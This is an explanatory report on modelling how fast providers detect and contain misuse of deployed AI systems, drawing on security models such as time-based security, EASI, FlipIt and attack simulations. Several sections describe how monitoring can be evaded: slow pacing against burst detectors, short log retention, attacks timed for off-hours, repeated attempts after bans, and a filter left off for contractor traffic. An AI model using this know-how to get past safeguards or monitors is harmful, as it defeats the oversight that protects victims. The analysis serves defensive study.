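# Modelling how quickly misuse of deployed AI systems is detected and stopped

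## What is timed when someone misuses an AI system

How likely is a provider today to stop someone who begins to misuse an AI system before the harm is done? The provider is the company that runs the system and gives customers access to it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A person misuses the system when they use it for a purpose the provider forbids, such as breaking into a computer network or running a fraud. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a human deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while a misaligned system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend.

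Providers publish enforcement figures. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. This total is a poor measure of how much misuse was stopped or how quickly. It combines bans for misuse with bans for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, and it leaves out misusers who were never caught. It also counts a ban that came a week after the damage the same as one that came in time.

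Modelling how quickly misuse is detected and stopped requires times as well as counts. Researchers in computer security and AI safety have built probabilistic models of the race between attackers and defenders. The question is whether these models can predict how often the defenders win.

### One case on a clock

In a hypothetical case, a customer pays for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs and works on a task for hours with little supervision. He tells it to break into a freight company's network and copy the company's customer records.

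| Monday | What happens | Moment on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent first probes the freight company's servers | First harmful act |
| 09:05 | An automated filter stores a suspicious score for one request; nobody looks at it | First signal |
| 15:00 | An automated review of the account's whole day recognises an intrusion | Detection |
| 17:00 | The provider closes the account and stops every running session | Containment |
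| 20:00 | Left alone, the agent would have finished copying the records out | Harm can no longer be prevented |

The detection time runs from the first harmful act until a person or an automated system recognises the activity as misuse, which took six hours in this example. The response time runs from detection to containment, which took another two hours. The attack time runs from the first harmful act until nobody can prevent the harm any more, and would have been eleven hours. Detection and response took eight hours in total, less than the attack time, so the defence succeeded with three hours to spare. Had the agent finished at 16:00, the provider would have detected the misuse but contained it too late.

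These moments are harder to identify in practice than the table suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable widely available model, released in September 2026, warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful workflow. The first harmful act may then be recognisable only in hindsight. The first signal causes a different problem. In the invented case, almost six hours passed between a record that could have revealed the misuse and anyone recognising it, so a provider that times from the first signal will report shorter times than one that times from the first harmful act. When the defence succeeds, nobody observes the last moment, so the 20:00 in the table is an estimate of when it would have happened.

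Containment means only that the misuser can do no further harm through the system. If the customer already has the freight company's passwords at 17:00, he can continue by hand or with another provider's model. Success on this clock means that there was still time to prevent the harm, though someone at the freight company may still have to do so.

An attack time of eleven hours seems plausible. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser in a laboratory, with experts supervising but contributing no ideas. The model took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to develop one for the official release. It succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A freight company's network is probably easier to attack than either.

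### How a provider monitors its users

Shah and colleagues define monitoring as detecting that someone is trying to access dangerous capabilities and responding in a way that keeps them from causing severe harm with whatever access they have. Providers split this work into several stages that run at very different speeds.

The fastest stage works within seconds, during the conversation. Providers run classifiers, which are programs trained to sort material into categories such as harmful and harmless, alongside the main model. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI applies classifiers to the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check determines whether it resumes or stops. All conversations also pass through a quick topic filter, which sends anything related to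 cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons to a slower model that blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another option, adding instructions in real time that steer the model away from a harmful reply. These measures do not achieve containment, because the customer in the invented case keeps his account after a blocked answer and can try again.

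Later review of logs takes anything from hours to weeks, and is needed because some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic summarises interactions and then analyses the summaries together, looking for accounts whose behaviour is a problem only in aggregate. This requires stored data. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of many organisations that previously had a no-storage arrangement. It then deletes whatever its systems have not flagged, unless the law requires otherwise. If a campaign unfolds over several months, reviewers therefore have only its latest part, unless something triggered a flag earlier.

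Even the 30-day retention period has an exception. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme under which business customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use two of Anthropic's strongest models with no retention. In the same announcement, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. On that reasoning, the slower stage has little data to analyse for those customers until then.

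Human investigation comes next and probably takes hours at best, or days where the evidence is spread across several accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Anthropic staff cannot by default read the conversations kept under the 30-day rule, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. A modeller has to decide whether to count this time as detection or response. It is part of detection if the flag was only grounds for suspicion, and part of response if the automated system had already identified misuse. The total is the same either way, but detection times are not comparable between providers that draw the line differently.

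The delay in closing an account comes from deciding to do it, since the closure itself takes moments. Providers often escalate in steps, and each step gives a real misuser more time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, warns the user if the requests continue, and only then bans them. Human reviewers look at the worst cases and report the user to the authorities.

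Banning users at the first flag would ban some innocent people, because monitors also flag harmless activity. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that a monitor flags, and a provider that lowers its threshold to catch misuse sooner will usually raise that rate. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. This is not a false-positive rate, since it covers only banned users who appealed, but it shows that mistaken bans are not rare.

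After the ban, the developer still has to repair the safeguard that let the misuse through. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours to account for newly found weaknesses. The developer also has to warn the victims, for whom the warning can matter more than the ban. There is less evidence on how quickly this happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" after disrupting an operation, so it is unclear how soon a company in the freight firm's position would be told. The public account comes much later, as the September 2026 edition covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as far back as December 2025.

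### The customer outside and the employee inside

The customer in the invented case is an external misuser, someone who works through a customer account, whether their own or a stolen one. An insider misuses access that the developer, or an organisation running the system, has granted. Both kinds of misuse are timed in the same way, but there is little reason to expect the times to be the same.

An external misuser uses the model with all its public safeguards in place, while an insider may reach versions or routes that lack some of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an access path contractors had exploited stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

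Insiders may also know what the organisation logs, who reviews flagged activity and when. Outsiders have to infer this from blocked answers and suspended accounts.

Misuse by an insider can be harder to notice than misuse by an outsider. A sudden request for attack code stands out on a new account, but not when it comes from a security engineer who asks for such code every working day, and a monitor that flagged all her requests would be useless to her employer. An employer does, however, know an insider's name and can withdraw all of that person's access at once, whereas a banned outsider may come back under another identity. Misuse through a stolen account is hard both to notice and to stop for good, because an outsider is acting under the name and habits of a trusted user. Anthropic describes the theft of business customers' credentials as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic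 for abnormal behaviour.

Response time also depends on who receives the alarm. Under the customer-storage scheme, Anthropic will send flags directly to the customer, whose own staff will handle them without an Anthropic employee needing to review them. This makes sense because many of these firms work under rules about who may see their data. But the response time then depends on the customer's security team, including its cover on nights and weekends, and an insider on that team might see the flag first. A model that uses one response time for all misuse would not capture these differences.

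### Catching a person and noticing a broken safeguard

The times discussed so far concern a single misuser. A provider must also notice when a safeguard has stopped working for everyone, which is a separate task, timed on its own.

The standard example is a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Clymer and colleagues call one universal when a person can apply it to any question with trivial effort and get the answer an unrestricted model would have given. Suppose the customer who attacked the freight company had found one on a public forum. Banning him would end his attack, but other readers of the forum could still use the jailbreak. The provider might also repair the weakness within a day and never learn who had used it.

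Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to make such a repair and bring the risk back down, though they call the figure arbitrary. It suits the harms they have in mind, which would take a novice weeks or months of work. They write that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast harms as an open question. A month would also be too slow for the freight company, whose records would be gone by the first evening.

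Providers find broken safeguards partly by catching people and studying what they did, and partly by attacking their own systems. The second method seems to be getting faster. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tested its biological-weapons classifiers with an automated system. Within 24 to 48 hours, the system matched or beat the best human submission from the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws and had run for weeks to months. This result concerns finding weaknesses through deliberate testing, and may not carry over to noticing that a safeguard is off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and that the setting that caused this also disabled the logging of flags. Better attacks on the classifiers elsewhere would not have revealed that they were off for this traffic.

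A broken safeguard also complicates modelling because it lengthens the detection times of many misusers at once, so their cases are not independent. A provider might stop nearly all misuse in ordinary weeks and almost none in a week when a safeguard is broken.

### Why an average does not answer the question

Detection times vary from case to case, and a probability distribution describes how likely each possible time is. For example, a provider might detect 50 of every 100 misusers within an hour, another 30 within a day and 15 more within a month, and never detect the last 5. The miss probability is then 5%. Those 5 misusers have no detection time, so any average detection time the provider publishes will leave them out.

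An average detection time leaves out misuse that is never detected, and it also doesn't show how detection times vary, which affects how many attacks are stopped. For example, two providers might each need two hours to respond after detecting misuse, and face attacks that take 11 hours. The first detects nine in ten misusers after one hour and the tenth after 191 hours, while the second detects every misuser after 20 hours. Both average 20 hours to detect misuse, but the first stops nine in ten attacks and the second stops none.

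Attack times vary too. Suppose detection and response together always take eight hours, while half of attacks take two hours and the other half take 20. The average attack takes eleven hours, which is longer than the provider needs, but the provider still fails to stop any of the two-hour attacks. The average times are therefore not enough to calculate how often detection and response finish before the attack does, which is the quantity that matters.

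A mathematician can often work out the answer on paper when the distributions are simple. When they are complicated, researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counting the outcomes. For the freight company, a computer would draw an attack time, a detection time and a response time from their distributions, record whether the defence came in time, and repeat. If the defence succeeds in 6,300 of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of success is 63%, and random variation in the draws will rarely shift it by more than one percentage point. More runs reduce that error further, but they don't make a guessed distribution of detection times more accurate.

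Clymer and colleagues apply the method to the broken-safeguard problem. Their program starts simulated misuse attempts on random dates, makes the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day, and measures over many runs how the frequency of successful attempts rises afterwards. They call the underlying model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

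## The mathematics of detecting an attack in time

Banks rate a vault by how long it would withstand a cutting torch. In the 1990s Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, proposed that the security of computer networks also be measured in time. In *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, he traces the idea to an evening in a Warsaw bar in 1996. He published it in *Time-based security explained* (1998). Under his rule, a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) take together. Protection time is the same as attack time (A), so his rule is the condition for defence success, A > D + R.

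Schwartau did not believe that anyone could measure how long a network's protection would last, so to be cautious he set that time to zero. That leaves detection time plus reaction time, D + R, which he called exposure. This is the time an intruder has to do damage. In his example, a monitor detects an attack in 10 seconds, and two minutes pass before someone on duty knows about it. That person needs five minutes to reach a place where they can act and two more to fix the problem. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company has to ask what an intruder could do in that time. Schwartau adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the length of a weekend from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. He concluded in Times Higher Education that companies should speed up detection and reaction and rely less on protection they cannot measure.

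Exposure is a sensible measure when damage grows by the minute, as in theft from a shop. It gives no success rate, because a defence with a protection time of zero never succeeds. With fixed times, the full rule can only give a yes or a no, but real times vary from case to case.

### From fixed times to probabilities

When the times are random, the rule becomes a probability, P(A > D + R), that the attack takes longer than detection and response combined. The simplest version needs four numbers. The attack and detection times are exponentially distributed with means a and d, the response always takes r hours, and the monitor never detects a share m of attacks. Exponential times are memoryless. If attacks take 48 hours on average, the chance that an ongoing attack finishes in the next hour is about 1 in 48, whether it began a minute ago or yesterday.

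This property makes the answer easy to derive. While both clocks run, the attack finishes at a rate of 1/a per hour and detection arrives at a rate of 1/d. The chance that detection arrives first is its share of the combined rate, (1/d) ÷ (1/a + 1/d), which simplifies to a/(a + d). At that moment the attack still has a hours to go on average, since it has no memory of the time already spent. The chance that it lasts at least another r hours is e^(−r/a). Multiplying these two chances together, and then by the share of cases that the monitor detects at all, gives:

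P(defence success) = (1 − m) × a/(a + d) × e^(−r/a)

If an attack takes 48 hours on average and a monitor takes 12 hours on average to detect it, with no missed cases, detection comes first in 48/60 of attacks, or 80%. If the response takes another 12 hours, 78% of the attacks detected in time are still unfinished when the response is complete, so the defence succeeds in 62% of all attacks. Plotting this probability against the response time gives a defence-success curve. Researchers who simulate attacks in software plot curves of the same kind.

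| Response time | Success when attacks average 48 hours | Success when attacks average 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 80% | 29% |
| 12 hours | 62% | 2% |
| 24 hours | 49% | 0.2% |
| 48 hours | 29% | practically 0% |

The right-hand column shows the results if attackers become ten times faster and defenders don't change. Even an instant response then stops only 29% of attacks, because the monitor still takes 12 hours on average and most attacks have finished by then. The formula depends only on the ratios d/a and r/a, so if attacks speed up tenfold, detection and response must both become ten times faster to keep the same success rate.

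Greater speed cannot make up for attacks that the monitor misses. If it misses one in five, every figure in the table falls by a fifth, and a provider that instantly detected and responded to the rest would still stop only 80% of attacks.

### The same average with a different shape

Few intrusions are memoryless. The intruder has to get in, look around, reach the right machine and copy the data, and one who has done the first three is closer to finishing than one who has just started. Suppose the 48-hour attack consists of four stages, each with an exponentially distributed duration averaging 12 hours, so that the total still averages 48 hours.

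With an instant response, the defender's success rate rises from 80% to 94%. Detection and each stage both take 12 hours on average, so each stage has an even chance of finishing before detection. The attacker has to complete all four stages before detection, which happens once in 16 attempts. The success rate improves because very short attacks become rare. About 22% of the memoryless attacks finish within 12 hours, but only 2% of the staged ones do.

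Very long attacks also become rare, which makes slow defences less successful. With a response time of 12 hours, the defence stops 84% of staged attacks and 62% of memoryless ones. At 48 hours it stops 29% of both, and at 72 hours it stops 9% of staged attacks and 18% of memoryless ones. A modeller who knows only the average attack time can therefore overestimate or underestimate the defence's success rate, depending on how quickly the defender responds.

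### Alarms that come too late

The models so far assume that the time to detection doesn't depend on what the attacker is doing. At a guarded building it does, because an intruder sets off a sensor when he reaches it. Engineers at Sandia Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, built a model around this fact, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977) introduced it in *EASI*, and it was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

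The analyst lists the intruder's tasks in order, with a mean and standard deviation for the time each one takes, and marks where the sensors are. For each sensor, the model compares the time the intruder still needs with the time the guards need to arrive, because an alarm is useful only if the guards arrive before the intruder finishes. The derivation in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) treats the two times as independent and normally distributed. The probability of interruption is then the sum, over all sensors, of the chance that the sensor is the first to raise an alarm multiplied by the chance that the guards still arrive in time.

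In their worked example, a saboteur crosses a fence and an open yard, breaks through two locked doors and reaches a vital component after 10.6 minutes on average. The guards need four minutes to respond. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of detecting him, and the sensors at the two doors have a 97% chance each. Any alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards. The camera therefore alerts them in 27% of attempts, with 7.6 minutes left, which is almost always enough. The sensor at the outer door is far more reliable, but he needs only another 3.6 minutes after it goes off, so the guards arrive in time only about one time in eight. When the sensor at the inner door goes off, he needs only six more seconds to reach the component.

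The probability of interruption is 35%, even though at least one alarm reaches the guards in about 99% of attempts. Judged by its detection rate alone, the building would seem almost perfectly protected, but the saboteur succeeds about two times in three. Bennett and Sasser then show that raising the camera's detection probability from 30% to 80% increases the probability of interruption to 75%, while halving the guards' response time instead increases it to 91%.

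Sandia National Laboratories was still teaching the method decades later. Its *Path Analysis* (2011) teaches trainees to find the critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's route where an alarm leaves the guards enough time to respond. In one exercise, the probability of interruption is 54% when the guards need 146 seconds and 88% when they need 90. Adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99%. The delay helps partly by moving the critical point closer to the target, so that sensors that used to go off too late now leave the guards enough time.

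This idea also applies to AI misuse. A classifier may detect the theft of the freight company's records while the agent is copying them, but if closing the account takes two hours, the alarm comes after the critical point. Providers that want to know how much misuse they stop should therefore record how far each attack had got when they detected it.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, EASI evaluates one path at a time, so an analyst who overlooks the easiest path will overestimate the chance of interruption. Interruption means only that the guards arrive, and the training exercise multiplies its probability by the chance that they then defeat the intruder. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013), also from Sandia, criticises the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard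 for uncertainty or for the efficiency people lose under stress. EASI includes standard deviations for the task times, but it treats the tasks as independent, as if an intruder who is slow at the first door were no more likely to be slow at the second.

### Estimating how long an attack takes

Engineers can time people climbing a building's fences. The attack time for a computer network is much harder to obtain, and Schwartau gave up on it. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to calculate it to find out how much a set of security improvements had helped a small industrial control system.

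They distinguish three situations. In the best one for the attacker, the machine has a known flaw and he already has a program that exploits it, which takes him one working day on average. If the machine has known flaws but he has no such program, he tries to find or write one, at 5.8 days per attempt. If he cannot use any of the known flaws, he has to wait for a new one or discover it himself, which takes an expert 21 days and a novice 193. The expected time to compromise is a weighted average:

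T = p × t₁ + (1 − p)(1 − u) × t₂ + (1 − p) × u × t₃

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three situations, p is the chance that the attacker has a working program ready, and u is the chance that none of the known flaws is useful to him. In the model, p is 1 − e^(−vn/k), where v is the number of flaws on the machine, n is the number of exploit programs the attacker has, and k is the number of flaws in a public database (9,447). An expert is assumed to have 450 programs and a novice 50.

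The most exposed machine in the control system had 19 serious flaws. An expert has a 60% chance of having a program ready to exploit one of them, in which case the attack takes one day. Otherwise it takes 5.8 days, since an expert can exploit any flaw at the first attempt. The average is 2.9 days. The improvements removed 86% of the system's flaws, but this machine still had 11, and the expert's average time rose only to 3.8 days. McQueen and colleagues put the increase at 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill, although the values they plot for novices, 55.5 and 79.1 days, imply 43%.

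They acknowledge that these numbers have little support. They chose the one working day "somewhat arbitrarily", as a value between the roughly four hours that pairs of amateurs needed in an experiment and the few days that an expert said it takes to prepare an attack. The percentages for every skill level come from one team member, who sorted 20 flaws by the skill needed to exploit them. The team also says its assumption that exploit programs are spread evenly over all flaws is incorrect. Nobody had validated the number of programs per skill level, or the shapes of the distributions for the first two situations.

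Two further problems arise when comparing these times with a defender's. The first is that they seem to mix working time with calendar time. The one day in the first situation is eight hours of work, while the 5.8 days are the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the release of a program that exploits it, presumably in calendar days. A monitor that runs around the clock can also detect the attack during the attacker's hours off, so those hours should be counted. The second problem is relying on the average. A provider that takes two days to detect and respond looks safe against an attack averaging 2.9 days, but 60% of these experts typically need only one.

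The model leaves out detection and response, though its creators, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, saw the problem. Their *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006) rejects an earlier model of terrorist attacks in which every detected attack fails, because a cyber attack may finish before anyone can act on the alarm. It then combines the times for individual machines in a graph and looks for the shortest route to the target. One such route takes 5.9 days, with 1 day to scout the system, 2.9 to break into the first machine and 2 to take control of the equipment. This method estimates how long each stage of an attack takes, but not how long detection takes.

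Although the model relies on guesswork, it shows why attack time is the parameter that AI is most likely to change. On that exposed machine, the attack time is 55.5 days for a novice and 2.9 days for an expert, a factor of 19. An AI system that gave novices an expert's abilities would cut their attack time by that factor, even if it did not make experts faster.

### Attackers who try again

The models so far describe a single attack by an attacker who follows a fixed plan. Real attackers come back, and they decide when based partly on what the defender does. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can model this behaviour.

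The best-known example in computer security is the game FlipIt. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes it as a contest between two players for control of a resource such as a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but neither knows who is in control at that moment. A player's payoff is the benefit from time in control minus the cost of their moves. A defender who resets the server daily wastes money if nobody is attacking, but yearly resets may leave an intruder in control for months.

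Farhang and Grossklags add Schwartau's protection, detection and reaction times to this game. In their version, the attacker attacks at regular intervals, and the defender checks the server at regular intervals and resets it if it has been compromised. If the defender checks often enough, the attacker holds the server after each attack for an average of half a checking interval, plus the detection time and the reaction time. Suppose the attacker attacks every 30 days, the defender checks every seven, and detection and reaction take a day each. The attacker then controls the server for an average of 5.5 days in every 30, and the defender controls it about 82% of the time.

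Because the protection time does not appear in that result, Farhang and Grossklags conclude that such a defender should concentrate on detection and reaction. This conclusion follows largely from an assumption they call pessimistic, that the defender cannot detect an attack in progress, so it is weaker independent support for Schwartau's advice than it appears. Under that assumption, every attack succeeds before the defender can detect it, and extra protection never gives the defender time to step in. They also treat all three times as constants and leave out attacks that the defender never detects.

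The game therefore suits some problems better than others. It fits the freight company poorly, because a thief who needs only one afternoon can succeed even if the company is in control 82% of the time. It fits a broken safeguard better. When people keep finding new universal jailbreaks and the provider keeps repairing them, the share of time during which a working one exists is a meaningful measure of risk.

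A game from Sandia, described in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), models the attack itself in more detail. An intruder starts with a phishing email to an employee and works towards the controls of a power grid in nine steps. At each step, he advances, stays where he is, or returns to the start because the defender has detected him. This makes the attack a Markov chain, a random process in which the next move depends only on the current position.

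The detection probabilities come from tests that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, ran on the products of 12 security companies. MITRE imitated the methods of a hacking group, as recorded in its ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. If six of the 12 products detected a step, Outkin and colleagues set the detection probability for that step at 50%. They compare three defenders. The least skilled recognises only traces already known to be malicious, the second also follows up specific alerts, and the most skilled can also interpret vague, general alerts. In one version of the attack, the intruder gets through without a setback about 80% of the time against the least skilled defender, 10% against the second and 6% against the most skilled.

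The 6% is the chance of escaping detection at every step, or 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.92 × 0.58. The true chance is probably higher, because a company uses the same product at every step rather than a new one drawn from the twelve. If some products are weak throughout, their customers miss whole attacks more than 6% of the time.

Outkin and colleagues also assume that any detection ends the attack at once, so their response time is zero. They acknowledge that the time information takes to get from a log to an analyst varies widely between defenders, and that they had no data on it. With realistic response times, more attacks would succeed.

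Even a 6% chance of success is worrying, because an intruder who fails can send another email, just as a banned customer can open another account. If every attempt has a 6% chance and the defender learns nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds is 52%. A provider could therefore stop 94% of attempts and still fail to stop most people who keep trying. Comparing two versions of the attack suggests that the remedy is to detect the intruder in the earlier steps, before he is in position. The best defender has a 67% chance of detecting him at the final step of one version and only 42% in the other. Yet he gets through unhindered 20% of the time in the first version and 6% in the second, because of the difference in detection at earlier steps.

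### What changes for an insider

Schwartau's figure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds does not cover insider attacks. The formula still applies to them, but nearly every number in it changes. The attack is shorter because an employee does not need to break in. Detection is slower and fails more often, but the response may be quicker.

The table starts from the four-stage attack by an outsider, with a mean detection time of 12 hours, a response time of 12 hours and a success rate of 84%. It then changes one number at a time. The values are invented, since modellers have to get real ones from incident records or experts.

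| What changes | Outsider | Insider | Defence success if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages left to complete, 12 hours each | 4 | 2 | 46% |
| Mean detection time | 12 hours | 48 hours | 48% |
| Miss probability | 0% | 20% | 67% |
| Response time | 12 hours | 1 hour | 93% |
| All four together | | | 28% |

The employer in this example responds 12 times faster than the provider did but still stops only 28% of attacks. Cutting the response time from one hour to zero would raise that share by about one percentage point. Against insiders like this one, spending on a faster response is largely wasted until the organisation improves detection or adds stages, for example by requiring a second person's approval.

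An insider can also choose when to attack, which affects the response time in a way the table leaves out. Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome, who hijacked the aircraft in February 2014 and flew it to Geneva. He told ground control what he was doing, so the detection time was as short as it could be. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch or at weekends, so the aircraft landed without an escort at 6:02 on a Monday morning. Nothing suggests that the co-pilot knew this, but an employee who knows when the security team is away can time an attack to face the longest response time rather than the average one.

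### Speed against stealth

All the calculations with the formula treat the attack time and the detection time as independent, and so does a simulation that draws each from its own distribution. In reality, the attacker's behaviour affects both. For example, an attacker who copies a database over a month instead of an hour may avoid causing a burst of traffic that a monitor can recognise.

Ignoring this link can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose half of all attackers finish in 10 hours and the monitor detects them after 9, while the other half finish in 100 hours and the monitor detects them after 99. With a response time of two hours, the defence never succeeds. A simulation that draws attack duration and detection time independently will pair the 100-hour attack with the 9-hour detection a quarter of the time, and give a success rate of 25%. If the monitor instead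 detected the two groups after 5 and 50 hours, the defence would always succeed, but the same simulation would give 75%.

The larger problem is that attackers can choose their pace. In the earlier example, the memoryless attack takes 48 hours, detection takes 12 hours on average, and the response takes another 12. Suppose the monitor looks for unusual bursts of activity, so that doubling the length of the attack quadruples the average time to detection.

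| Attacker's pace | Mean attack time | Mean detection time | Defence success | Success if detection still took 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster | 4.8 hours | 7 minutes | 8% | 2% |
| Normal | 48 hours | 12 hours | 62% | 62% |
| Four times slower | 192 hours | 192 hours | 47% | 88% |
| Ten times slower | 480 hours | 1,200 hours | 28% | 95% |

The last column shows what a modeller would predict by accounting for slower attacks but leaving the detection time unchanged. Under that assumption, slowing down hurts an attacker's chances, and the slowest attackers almost always fail. When detection time depends on the attack's pace, the slowest attackers succeed more than seven times in ten.

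Whether an attacker benefits from going slowly depends on the monitor. If the monitor reacts to individual suspicious acts and not to their rate, an attacker who takes twice as long is detected twice as late, so he gains nothing by going slowly. A 30-day limit on stored logs, however, favours the slow attacker.

In the game by Outkin and colleagues, the attacker spreads out his emails and sends only one at a time so that he is less likely to be noticed. But the version with hourly time steps treats advancing and being detected as independent events, and its detection probabilities would stay the same if he sent a hundred emails in a morning. In that version, lingering at a step of the attack only gives the defender more hours to detect him.

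The attacker's best pace also depends on the defence. In the table, rushing works best because the provider takes 12 hours to act, even though the monitor detects the attack within minutes. If the provider cut its response time to one hour, it would stop 79% of hurried attacks instead of 8%, but only 29% of the slowest attacks instead of 28%. A sensible attacker would then slow down, and the detection times the provider had measured on hurried attacks would no longer describe the attacks it faced.

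## Simulations of cyber attack and defence

A simulation works through each attack step by step, so it can include an attacker who reacts to the defence, an analyst who misjudges an alarm, or a period when several cases need the same staff at once. Formulas become unwieldy when they have to cover such things. *Simulation in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of the field, calls modelling and simulation a powerful tool for analysing complex threats.

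Organisations can also have people play the attacker and the defender. In *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense*, a report for NATO, Lange, Kott and colleagues (2017) point out that such wargames are hard to repeat and give little basis for general conclusions. Simulated people can play the same game thousands of times, but the modeller must put a number on every piece of their behaviour, and must guess it where there is no data.

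### Cohen's millions of attacks

Fred Cohen, a computer scientist known for early research on computer viruses, carried out a large study of this kind in the 1990s. He had already published classifications of attacks and of defences, which he probably used to build the simulation. dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists them under 1997 and 1998, along with a cause-and-effect model.

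Each run of such a simulation follows one attacker, who attempts a step, spends time on it, succeeds or fails by chance, and continues until they reach their goal or the defender stops them. Cohen (1999), in *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, began with individual runs and then ran batches of a few thousand, first with attacks alone and then with defences. The batches without defences show how long an attacker needs if nobody interferes, and those with defences show how many attackers are stopped.

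He then ran the simulation millions of times on scores of parallel processors, varying several parameters. Five parameters with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, so even five million runs leave only 50 for each. With 50 runs, the estimated success rate for a combination can easily be wrong by 14 percentage points.

Cohen examined how attack success varied with how quickly the defender detected and reacted, the strength of the defence, and the type of attacker. He found that strength and time interact and that their effects are not proportional, so doubling either one need not double the benefit. He also added costs to convert success rates into expected losses.

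Later papers quote success rates from Cohen's study for skilled attackers who have 10, 20 or 30 hours before the defender responds. These rates are second-hand, and Cohen's abstract gives no figures. Anyone using them would need to know which attacker and defender they describe, and whether the hours run from the first harmful act or from detection. The starting point matters because a defender who takes two days to notice an attack and 10 hours to respond gives the attacker 58 hours.

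Cohen's simulation computes success rates and expected losses from assumed attacker skills and defender strengths. He reviews how sensitive these results are to changes in the parameters and, by his own account, discusses validation only briefly. Sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions matter most, but checking whether they are right requires a comparison with real attacks.

### Reading a success curve

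The four-stage attack from the previous section, with stages averaging 12 hours each, can illustrate such a curve. Suppose the defender always needs the same total time to detect and respond, and a stronger defence, perhaps with better passwords and fewer flaws, doubles the time the attacker needs for each stage.

| Detection plus response | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed against the stronger defence |
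|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 2% |
| 48 hours | 57% | 14% |
| 72 hours | 85% | 35% |
| 96 hours | 96% | 57% |
| 120 hours | 99% | 73% |
| 240 hours | practically 100% | 99% |

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A team that cuts its total time from 120 hours to 96 stops only another 3% of attacks, but cutting it from 96 hours to 48 would stop another 39%. Managers who see only the first result may wrongly conclude that speed hardly matters. A team that already needs only 12 hours would gain almost nothing from being faster.

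The value of the stronger defence also depends on how quickly the defender responds. It prevents about 12 in every 100 attacks from succeeding if the defender needs 24 hours to respond, more than 40 if the defender needs 48, and about one if the defender needs 240. An organisation that responds very slowly could therefore test a security improvement and dismiss it, even though it would help a faster team a great deal.

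These percentages describe one kind of attack. If a provider faces both hasty thefts and month-long campaigns, the combined curve may have a steep part for each and a flat stretch between them. Success rates at two or three response times would then be a poor guide to the rates in between.

### A response team and its workload

Cohen varied the reaction time as a parameter, but in a real organisation it depends on who is at work and what else they have to do. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories simulated this in *Simulation of Workflow and Threat Characteristics for Cyber Security Incident Response Teams* (2014) by interviewing analysts from Sandia's own response team and turning the team's working routine into a program.

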